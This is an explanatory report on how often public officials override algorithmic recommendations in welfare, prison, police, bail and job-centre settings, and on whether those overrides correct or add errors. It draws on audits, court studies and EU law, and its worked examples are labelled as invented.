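# Do public officials override AI recommendations, and does it prevent errors?

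## What an override is and when it prevents an error

Public agencies in many countries use software to help officials decide individual cases. A job centre may use it to estimate who will stay unemployed, a child-protection agency to rank reports of neglect, and a court to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The software gives the official a recommendation, which may be a suggested decision, a category or a risk score, and the official then makes the final decision. An override (some studies call it a deviation) is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that officials override.

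Having officials review software's recommendations is a compromise. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, traces it to two conflicting demands: officials should apply the same rules to everyone, and they should respond to each person's circumstances. The software is meant to make decisions accurate and consistent, while the official supplies discretion and, supporters hope, catches the software's mistakes. Whether officials do catch them depends on which recommendations they override, not just how many.

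### One case from application to decision

A Dutch city uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide whether applicants qualify for welfare benefits. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the tool in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, using the city's public register of algorithms, internal documents, and interviews and workshops with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil-society groups. Avola is a rule engine, which means that its developers turned the written law on benefits into software rules. Legal experts validated the result. Most research on overrides concerns statistical models, which use past cases to estimate how likely an event is, but the steps are much the same for both.

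Avola applies the coded rules to an applicant's details, some of which come from government databases, and returns a recommendation on eligibility. The caseworker reads it, considers whatever else is known about the applicant, and decides. Disagreeing may take more work than agreeing. A legal adviser who took part in the workshops said a caseworker may feel pressure when short of time and required to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. An applicant who is refused can complain to the municipality or the ombudsman, or go to court.

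de Troya and colleagues also trace how this could go wrong, in a hypothetical case. The applicant's record is out of date, because the applicant never updated it or because a server failed. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusal. The caseworker, who thinks of Avola as simply implementing the law, approves, and a person who qualifies for benefits gets none. An override at that point would have prevented the error. How often this happens in the city is unknown. Its own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights noted that nobody tracked error metrics, and it dismissed the question of errors with the remark that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

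### What counts as an override

Overrides are easy to count when the tool recommends a category. For example, a tool returns "eligible" or "not eligible", the caseworker picks one of the two, and anyone with access to the records can compare the recommendation with the decision.

Overrides are harder to count when a tool gives a risk score. COMPAS, a tool that some US judges see when they decide on bail or sentences, predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The score doesn't recommend a decision, so a researcher counting overrides has to choose a cutoff. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10 and a judge releases a defendant who scores 7. The judge has overridden the tool if the researcher treats 7 and above as a recommendation to detain, but has followed it if the cutoff is 8. The same decisions can therefore yield quite different override rates, and two published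 rates for risk scores are comparable only if the researchers chose comparable cutoffs.

Other agencies attach a default action to a high score or a warning flag and let staff set it aside only with a supervisor's approval. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the arrangements agencies already use. Requiring approval makes overriding more work and changes what the records contain. If a caseworker disagrees with the flag but the supervisor refuses to lift it, the final decision matches the recommendation and the agency records no override, even though an official spotted a possible mistake. An agency can measure this disagreement only if it logs refused requests.

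An official who accepts a recommendation may have deferred to it or may have reached the same view independently. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that followed a COMPAS assessment, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. A low override rate could reflect blind deference, independent agreement, or a tool that is nearly always right.

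### The arithmetic of review

Some decisions have two options, such as granting or refusing a benefit. If we assume for now that someone knows the right answer, each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Official accepts | Official overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Right decision | Harmful override: a new error |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | The tool's error stands | Corrective override: the error disappears |

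The errors that remain after review are the wrong recommendations that officials accepted plus the right ones that they overrode. That gives a simple formula:

errors after review = tool errors − corrective overrides + harmful overrides

The formula works only when there are two options. With three or more, an official can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer.

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them, and staff override 50 recommendations. If 30 of those overrides are corrective and 20 harmful, errors fall to 100 − 30 + 20 = 90. If staff instead pick the 50 cases at random, about 5 of the overrides will be corrective and 45 harmful, because one recommendation in ten is wrong. Errors then rise to about 100 − 5 + 45 = 140. The override rate is 5% in both cases. Even in the better case, staff leave 70 wrong recommendations in place.

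Overrides reduce errors only when more than half of the overrides are corrective, because each corrective override removes one error and each harmful one adds one. The more accurate the tool, the better staff must be at telling wrong recommendations from right ones to reach that threshold. In the example, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so staff must be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to break even. The staff who cut errors to 90 overrode 30% of the wrong recommendations and about 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 13.5. Had the tool been wrong in 300 cases out of 1,000, the break-even ratio would have been about 2.3.

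Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which few agencies would accept. Suppose wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly granting one. Changing a recommended refusal to a grant then either removes the more harmful error or adds the less harmful one, so these overrides do more good than harm if more than one in five is corrective. When officials change recommended grants to refusals, more than four in five of the overrides must be corrective. In general, the threshold is the harm done by the error that a harmful override would add, divided by the combined harm of the two types of error.

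Whether overrides reduce harm can depend on their direction. In the example of 50 overrides, 30 of them corrective, the number of errors falls from 100 to 90 in either direction. But if a wrongful grant counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as four, total harm falls by 100 units if all 50 overrides turned refusals into grants, and rises by 50 units if they all turned grants into refusals. A study that reports only how many overrides were corrective therefore omits information an agency needs.

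The 100 tool errors in the example are the algorithm-only benchmark, an estimate of how many errors would have occurred if officials had followed every recommendation. Comparing officials with this benchmark is different from comparing them with officials who work without a tool. Officials may decide better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool alone, if most of their overrides are harmful. Green reads the experimental literature in roughly this way, finding that advice from an algorithm can improve people's predictions but that people are typically wrong about when to depart from it.

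### Automation bias and selective adherence

Two patterns of behaviour could lead officials to the errors shown in the table. The first, automation bias, means following a tool although other available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a caseworker might approve a refusal even though the applicant's file contains a recent payslip that contradicts it. According to Green, psychologists who study automation distinguish between acting on wrong advice despite contrary evidence and failing to act because the system raised no alert. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. If nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation, accepting it may still produce an error, but this is not automation bias because the official had no means of catching the error.

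Selective adherence means following a tool mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. An official who expects one group of claimants to cheat may accept every high fraud score for that group and dismiss high scores for others. Automation bias should lead to too few overrides, but selective adherence can occur at any override rate because it concerns whose recommendations the official overrides. Caseload-wide totals can also hide it, because corrective overrides for one group may offset harmful ones for another.

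### Outcomes that nobody sees

Unlike in the cases so far, working agencies usually do not know the right answer, partly because they never see the outcome of the decision they did not take. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A risk tool predicts whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, neither can ordinarily happen, so nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

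When a judge releases a defendant despite a tool favouring detention, it later becomes clear whether the defendant returned to court. But when a judge detains a defendant despite the tool favouring release, the records can't show whether the override prevented a crime or jailed a harmless person. Child-protection hotlines have a similar gap, because, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes, outcomes are observed only for the reports that staff decide to investigate.

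Suppose that, in the earlier example, 40 of the 50 overrides went in the hidden direction and 6 of the 10 visible ones were corrective. The 40 hidden overrides could all be corrective or all be harmful, so the number of errors after review could be anywhere from 58 to 138. Even that range assumes we know the tool was wrong 100 times, and the same missing outcomes make that number hard to establish.

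Statisticians can fill such gaps from the visible cases, but only under demanding conditions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selective samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything relevant. One reason is that if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the data include no released defendants of that kind to estimate from. The problem is harder when the official knew more than the tool did. A judge who has watched the defendant in court may release only the high scorers who seem reliable, and their good record is then weak evidence about the high scorers in jail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for that situation, and only for particular ways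 of scoring errors. A single estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the official's choice was unrelated to the hidden outcome, and that every type of case had some chance of either decision.

As-if random assignment partly solves this problem. If a rota or some other process unrelated to the case decides which official gets it, lenient and strict officials receive similar caseloads. The lenient judge then releases some defendants of a kind that the strict judge detains, and their outcomes suggest what would have happened if the strict judge had released such defendants too. Other researchers compare overrides with what happened to people later, as in a study of Swedish job centres.

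Even if every outcome were known, people would still disagree about what the right answer was. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect that for many decisions under human oversight, the true, unbiased result will be difficult or impossible to identify. One problem is the outcome used as the measure. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Another is that a prediction covers only part of the decision. As Green points out, judges deciding on pretrial release must weigh considerations that the risk tools leave out, so a judge can have a good legal reason to depart from an accurate score. Chance also matters, since a defendant with a one-in-ten risk of missing court will sometimes miss it, which does not make the release a mistake. Eligibility for a benefit is easier to judge, because a second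 caseworker or a court can in principle check the facts against the law.

### What European law requires

European law relies on officials' power to override but does not specify how well they must use it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article therefore does not apply if a human contributes to the decision. In 2018 guidance quoted by Green, the EU's data-protection authorities required this oversight to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture".

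According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

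Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

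Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in how the Act divides duties. The provider, usually a company, must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the agency using the system, where workload and management affect how officials read a recommendation. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 contains a test of whether overrides correct more errors than they cause.

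### Safeguard, source of error or false assurance

Most legislators, agencies and vendors treat human review as a safeguard. The European Commission called human oversight "strictly necessary" when it proposed the AI Act. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, advised staff to use their professional judgement and override the computed risk where appropriate. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended their child-protection tool in similar terms. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard for policymakers in the United States now, and warns that it can turn into "procedural theater". The argument for review is that officials may know relevant facts that nobody entered into the model. For example, a caseworker may know that a record is out of date or that an applicant has just left hospital.

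A second camp worries that overrides reintroduce human error. In 2021, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued for algorithms as a remedy for bias and "noise", the unwanted variation in how different people judge similar cases. By that reasoning, an official who overrides a consistent tool brings back the inconsistency the agency bought it to remove. The studies of American courts that Green collects provide some support for this view. They found that judges in several jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often decided more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. These findings are evidence against judges' discretion, but how strong that evidence is depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a crime by someone released.

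Green accepts much of that evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed the official's discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He first objects, on empirical grounds, that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In terms of the formula, he expects harmful overrides to outnumber corrective ones. One reason he gives is that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

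Green's second objection is that policymakers who assume review works approve tools they would otherwise reject, and blame for failures shifts from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green adds that this shift would do harm even if review were reliable, so no number of corrective overrides could fully answer his objection. He also criticises guidance under which an agency's decisions may be treated as solely automated if its staff agree with the tool too often. The arithmetic supports this criticism, because staff who override more often merely to prove their independence will probably move towards the random case, in which errors rose from 100 to 140.

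The empirical objection is the easier of the two to challenge. Green's sources range from simulated decisions by laypeople to the records of working courts, and he notes an exception, an evaluation in which Allegheny staff overrode many of their tool's errors. He also leaves open how much better design could help, for instance by having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. But he objects to assuming the answer without evidence. Under his proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it could use the tool.

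## How often staff override: counts from systems in use

The simplest way to start testing human review is to count how often staff override the tool. Two of the most quoted counts come from Spain, one from Catalan prisons and one from the police. Both suggest that staff nearly always keep the tool's result, but both are less certain than readers might assume from how often they are quoted.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

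Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates each prisoner's risk of reoffending, reoffending violently, being violent in prison, self-harming, and breaching the sentence, for example by not returning from leave. Staff assess each prisoner every six months and enter their answers into a program that adds up weighted points. An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), describes two versions. A quick screening uses 10 factors and rates each risk low or high. Prisoners who score high on any risk, and most of those convicted of violent offences, get a full assessment, which uses 43 factors and rates each risk low, medium or high. Staff can change a level they disagree with. The result then goes into the file that prison boards and judges use to decide on leave or parole.

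There are three published figures for how often staff override RisCanvi, an algorithm that helps decide whether inmates in Catalonia are paroled. Pascual's *RisCanvi* (El País, 2021) cites Jordi Camps, who runs rehabilitation services for the Catalan prison administration, as saying that staff change the result in only 1% of cases. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Camps said that staff agree with the algorithm in "95% of cases, if not more", so the override rate could be up to 5%. The magazine Telos cites a 2021 article in the newspaper La Vanguardia, which reported that staff had contradicted the tool in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,870 times.

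Camps's two figures may describe different acts. The 1% refers to the professional who prepares the report and changes a level that seems unsuitable. The 95% refers to about a hundred "validators", who check whether the answers their colleagues entered fit the level the program returned.

The 3.2% is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that it is unclear what counts as a use. Dribia Data Research's extract from the prison database holds 220,672 assessments from 2010 to 2021, made up of 104,604 full assessments, 70,270 screenings and 45,798 exit records with no risk factors filled in. None of these numbers is close to the 89,638 uses behind the 3.2%. Each assessment also rates several risks. If each use showed staff five risk levels and each of the 2,870 overrides changed one of them, staff changed less than 0.7% of the levels they saw.

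All three figures date from around 2021 and describe a tool that the government has since planned to change. Dribia Data Research recommended a new model, or at least new cut-offs between the levels. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (February 2025) reported that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year. In the study Ara describes, 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in a violent incident between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or the last one had expired. Override rates leave these prisoners out, because staff had no recommendation to override.

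### VioGén and the Spanish police

Spanish police have used VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire when the woman makes her complaint, and the program returns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Each level comes with protective measures. At the lowest levels officers check on the woman occasionally, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

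Officials say that police accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, gives the same figure. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites Eticas and reports that about 5% of ratings are changed. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study.

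These are probably not four independent counts. Eticas is unlikely to have counted overrides in police records itself, because it audited the system from outside, by reverse engineering, after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit. The officials quoted in 2024 may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old number. Either way, the figure predates VioGén 2, the revised version the ministry presented after the New York Times investigation.

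The 5% also covers disagreement in only one direction. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers may raise the level but never lower it, and must write an additional report when they disagree with the tool. An officer who thinks a woman's level is too high therefore cannot override it.

Someone certainly should have raised some of the ratings. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star's article, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims negligible or low. It is harder to tell how many of these cases an attentive officer could have caught, because some women correctly rated low will still be attacked. The review also covered only women who had been killed, so it can't show how many women with similar files were safe.

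### The published rates side by side

The lowest and highest override rates in the table below both come from job centres. Polish clerks overrode a profiling tool in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, while Swedish caseworkers depart from theirs in 13.5% of cases on average.

| Country and agency | Tool | Period | Override rate | Unit counted | Source |
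|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, job centres | Profiling into three groups | After 2014; government set to abolish the tool by December 2019 | Just under 1% | Profiles that clerks changed | AlgorithmWatch, from "early statistics" |
| Catalonia, prisons | RisCanvi | As of 2021 | 1% | Results that the professional writing the report changed | Pascual, quoting an official |
| Catalonia, prisons | RisCanvi | 2009 to 2021 | 3.2% | "Uses" of the tool, 89,638 in all | Telos, from La Vanguardia |
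| Catalonia, prisons | RisCanvi | Around 2021 | Up to 5% | Results that differ from the validators' decision | AlgorithmWatch, quoting the same official |
| Spain, police | VioGén | 2014, repeated until 2026 | About 5% | Risk levels that officers changed, upwards only | AlgorithmWatch, The Star |
| Sweden, job centres | Statistical assessment of jobseekers | – | 13.5% on average | Decisions that depart from the recommendation | The study of Swedish job centres |

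Override rates can be much higher elsewhere. In a review of research on American courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a trial in which judges departed from a pretrial risk tool about 30% of the time. Judges are a special case because they are independent and don't answer to the managers who bought the tool. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that rates of 1% to 5% are typical of people working with software.

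Some general figures aren't tied to any agency. Martínez Cristóbal, citing a source called Vorlux AI, writes that workers in the public and private sectors accept between 70% and 90% of algorithmic recommendations, even obviously wrong ones. The table omits this figure because he doesn't name a tool, a task or a specific group of workers for it.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The agencies in the table differ in what they count and in what they let staff do, so their rates don't show that staff are most obedient in Poland and most independent in Sweden.

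The choice of which cases to count can more than double an override rate. Suppose a prison service carries out 600 quick screenings, nearly all of them of obviously low-risk prisoners, and staff override 3. It also carries out 400 full assessments, and staff override 28. The override rate is 3.1% if the service counts all 1,000 cases and 7% if it counts only full assessments, although the staff made the same decisions. An agency that applies its tool to everybody will therefore tend to report a lower rate than one that uses it only for difficult cases.

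Override rates also depend on whether the researcher looks at the risk level or at the decision that follows. Camps stresses that a RisCanvi rating does not determine whether a prisoner gets out. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that staff may respond to a high rating by shortening the leave or fitting an electronic tag. If staff leave a "high" rating unchanged and the board grants leave anyway, a researcher who counts changed ratings would record agreement, while one who treats "high" as advice to refuse leave would record an override. In Poland the profile and the decision were much more closely linked, because the profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for.

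Some tools restrict how officials can disagree with them. VioGén lets officials raise its risk rating but not lower it. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement instead removed release from the recommendations its detention tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, could make. After a change like that, a release can never count as agreement with the tool, and the override rate may rise or fall even if officers detain and release the same people as before.

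Finally, agencies differ in how much extra work they require from staff who override a recommendation. A VioGén officer who disagrees with the system has to write an extra report. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends cases for immigration staff to act on, and officials must give written reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Staff with the same doubts may therefore override at different rates in different agencies.

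### How changed answers hide disagreement

Officials often supply the information that the tool uses, which gives them a way to disagree without overriding. They can change an answer and run the tool again. RisCanvi shows how little this can take. Dribia Data Research sets out the points for one of its screenings, which rates the risk of violence inside the prison:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted, as opposed to awaiting trial | −3 |
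| History of violence | +3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | +3 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | +3 |
| Lack of money | +2 |

A prisoner with fewer than 5 points counts as low risk. In the audit's example, a convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, and so counts as low risk.

Suppose the psychologist who interviewed this prisoner thinks he is dangerous, and his file contains an ambiguous remark about drinking. If she answers "yes" to drug or alcohol problems, his score rises to 5 and the tool rates him high. Because that rating matches her view, no override is recorded. Her answer may be correct, or she may have chosen it to get the rating she wanted, but the stored result is the same. The full assessment leaves more room for this, because staff must judge such things as impulsiveness and difficulty getting on with others.

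Suppose staff disagree with the tool's first result in 60 of 1,000 assessments. They log an override in 20 cases, and in the other 40 they change the answers until the tool agrees. The agency reports an override rate of 2%, although staff disagreed 6% of the time.

The changed answers also distort any estimate of the tool's accuracy. Suppose the first results were wrong in 100 cases, and the 40 changes corrected 25 of these errors but introduced 15 new ones. The database would then contain 90 wrong results. An auditor who used the stored results as the algorithm-only benchmark would credit the tool with an improvement that staff made. If staff had made more bad changes than good ones, the auditor would blame the tool for their mistakes. This example doesn't show that Catalan staff adjust answers in this way. An agency can find out whether its staff do so only by saving the first answers and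 result along with the final ones.

### What a very low rate can mean

An override rate of 1% or 2% is not reassuring, because RisCanvi is wrong more often than that. Dribia Data Research compared its ratings with what prisoners later did, treating "high" as a prediction that the event would happen and "medium" or "low" as a prediction that it would not. By that measure, full assessments were wrong in between 13% and 31% of cases, depending on the risk being assessed. Even if staff had overridden 5% of the ratings and every override had corrected an error, more than half of the errors would have remained.

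This does not prove that staff were careless, because the audit judges ratings with hindsight. A high rating may lead staff to take precautions that prevent the event, which makes a sound rating look like an error. Staff may also have had little to add to the algorithm's rating. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that a person given the same 43 items predicts about as well as the algorithm. If so, staff who see only those items have no good way to tell which ratings are wrong, and their overrides could easily do more harm than good.

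In a later account of his research, Castillo Ocaranza writes that the tool tends to be more lenient than human experts. If prison staff are as severe as those experts, they should often want to raise a rating, yet they hardly ever change one. Some may be deferring to the tool, or adjusting the answers to get the rating they want. This inference is tentative, because prison staff may judge differently from experts in a research comparison.

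People who know the Spanish systems disagree about what the low override rates mean. Camps says RisCanvi was meant to make staff apply the same criteria, and that it tempers their own biases. His example is rapists, who often behave very well in prison and so may seem safer than they are. On this view, low rates are a sign of success. Gemma Galdón, who heads Eticas, worries that without very clear instructions some users will trust the software and simply approve what it produces.

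Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials accept recommendations to protect themselves. If they contradict the tool and someone gets hurt, they alone are blamed, but if they follow it, the harm is treated as a failure of the procedure. This is plausible for a prison official who lowers a prisoner's risk level before leave, but it doesn't fit VioGén well. He gives the example of an abuser who attacked again after an official lowered his alert level, yet he also says that police officers can't lower the level. Raising it should protect them from blame. The extra report and the heavy workload, which he also mentions, seem likelier reasons for the low override rate there.

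To find out which explanation is right, an agency would need more than a count of overrides. It could ask staff to record their own rating in a sample of cases before they see the tool's. Suppose staff end up agreeing with the tool in 97 cases out of 100. If their first ratings matched the tool's in those 97, the low override rate reflects independent agreement. If they matched in only 80, the recommendation changed the official's mind in at least 17 cases. That could still be good, because the tool may have been right in most of them. To check, the agency could give the files, without the recommendations, to a second group of experienced staff and see whether overrides are more common where this group thinks the tool was wrong.

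It is easier to test whether the extra work of overriding discourages it. The police could drop the additional report in some stations and keep it in others. If the override rate rose sharply in the stations that dropped it, the report had been deterring officers who disagreed with the recommendation. Logs of the requests that supervisors refused, and of the time officials spend on a case before accepting the recommendation, would also help.

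Few agencies publish how often their staff override AI recommendations. The Spanish and Polish figures come from interviews with officials, newspaper articles and statistics of uncertain origin, not from a regular public series. Public registers of algorithms could publish this rate, but Telos reports that they remain rare, although Catalonia, the Valencian Community and the Basque Country have started them, and that there is no European standard for comparing systems across countries. Dribia Data Research recommended that the Catalan prison service report on RisCanvi's accuracy and biases at least every six months. Adding the number of overrides, their direction and the reasons staff gave would take little extra work, provided the service also kept the answers staff first entered.

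## Studies that compare overrides with later outcomes

Counting overrides does not show whether they were right. To find that out, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, and compare that with what did happen. Economists have done this for judges in an American city and for caseworkers in Swedish job centres, and a related study follows parolees in the state of Georgia.

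### How to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved alone

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if an algorithm had made the bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial. Judges in the city see a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, based on a risk score, and then make their own decision. The estimate is difficult because of the selective labels problem. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, and no one can observe whether those defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

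The method relies on cases being assigned to judges as if at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose we want to know what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Judges released most of these defendants, but not all. The following figures are invented.

| Judge | Share of low scorers released | Misconduct among the low scorers released |
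|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 13% |
| B | 90% | 14% |
| C | 95% | 15% |

Since all three judges saw similar low scorers, the rise in misconduct from A to C comes from the extra people the more lenient judges release. Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases every low scorer gives a misconduct rate of 16%. The algorithm would release the same people as that judge, so 16% is also the estimate for the algorithm.

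Suppose a real judge released 80% of all the defendants she saw, whatever their scores, and 18% of those she released committed misconduct. Her overrides then raised misconduct by two percentage points. The release rates have to match because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, however poor her judgement. At equal rates, the difference depends only on whom she released. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but released more people would do exactly as well as the algorithm at her own release rate. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for many cutoffs to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's rate. They then allow for chance, because a judge with few cases can do well or badly by luck.

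The weak point is extending the line from 95% to 100%. In the example, the line implies that 35% of the low scorers whom even judge C detained would have committed misconduct if released. If none of them would have, the algorithm's rate falls to 14.25%. If all of them would have, it rises to 19.25%, and the judge with 18% does better than the algorithm. This matters less the closer the most lenient officials come to releasing everyone. Angelova and colleagues report similar results with a more flexible line, and with a version that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then calculates the best and worst cases for everyone else.

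### Bail judges

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% relative to the mean. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges in the study at 62, so this group is about six people.

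An agency could not have picked out those six from their override rates, because successful and unsuccessful judges overrode about equally often. The two groups also overrode for defendants who looked similar in the data, and had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, substance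 abuse and money.

All these judges had information the software lacked, but most of them would have made better decisions by ignoring it. This complicates the usual argument for human review, which is that officials have such information.

Caseworkers may not do as badly, because judges are not administrative staff and bail is an unusually simple decision. The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which detention nearly always prevents. A caseworker may also have to apply eligibility rules, consider what the applicant wants, and judge whether the available help would do any good.

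The result may also depend on the tool, since overriding a less accurate one is more likely to correct an error. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial of a different bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment. When that tool and the judges disagreed, its recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations alone would have misclassified more defendants than judges deciding without them.

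### The Swedish employment service

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the same method to administrative staff. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to predict whether a jobseeker will find work without help within six months. The algorithm's 26 inputs include age, country of birth, occupation, previous unemployment, and the income and unemployment rate of the person's postcode area. The caseworker sees a recommendation but not the score behind it. The options are searching alone, job search assistance from a private provider, and intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course.

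Jobseekers register online and book a slot for a remote meeting. The agency then allocates caseworkers to slots in no systematic way, so nobody can choose a lenient one. Rambjer checked this and found that traits that strongly predict the score, such as disability and country of birth, were almost unrelated to how often the caseworker left people to search alone. The study excludes people under 25 and people who went through local offices, such as those who needed a translator, so it provides little evidence about some of the jobseekers who find it hardest to get work.

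The main analysis covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Rambjer also gives a breakdown for a slightly larger sample:

| Recommendation | Caseworker chose: search alone | Caseworker chose: job search assistance | Caseworker chose: intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

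Caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations on average, and the rate depended heavily on what the tool recommended. They overrode only 9% of recommendations to search alone, but when the tool recommended some kind of programme, they left the person to search alone in 54% of cases. Most overrides still put people into programmes, because the tool recommended searching alone much more often. The average would be about 15% if it included the 2,008 people whom caseworkers moved from one kind of programme to another.

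The table has two zeros because, in 2022, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move somebody into job search assistance against the recommendation. The zeros don't measure how many caseworkers wanted to do so. To move somebody out of job search assistance, caseworkers only had to record a reason. The agency strongly advised against such moves, but caseworkers still left about 40% of the people recommended for job search assistance to search alone. The extra report that Spanish police must write may discourage overrides, but the Swedish figures suggest that a little paperwork does not always do so.

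In borderline cases, the Swedish caseworkers seem to have decided much as they would have without the tool. They overrode about 70% of recommendations for people just below the cutoff for searching alone. If the recommendations had influenced them, people just above the cutoff should have been much more likely to search alone than people just below it, but Rambjer found no such jump.

### What the overrides did to employment

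Rambjer's first measure is the share of people left to look for work alone who found a full-time job within six months. A high share suggests that the agency chose the right people to leave alone and kept its programmes for those who needed them.

Caseworkers left 87.4% of jobseekers to search alone, and 56.5% of that group found work. If the algorithm had left the same share to search alone, the group's employment rate would have been 1.3 percentage points higher. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, 91% of jobseekers would have searched alone and 56.6% of them would have found work. The two employment rates are nearly equal, but the caseworkers' rate should have been higher, because leaving fewer people to search alone let them put more of the weakest jobseekers into programmes.

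Caseworkers left people to search alone in roughly 114,000 decisions, so that gap amounts to about 1,500 cases in which a person who would not find work alone got no programme and a person who would have found work alone got one. The gap does not mean that 1.3% of jobseekers lost a job.

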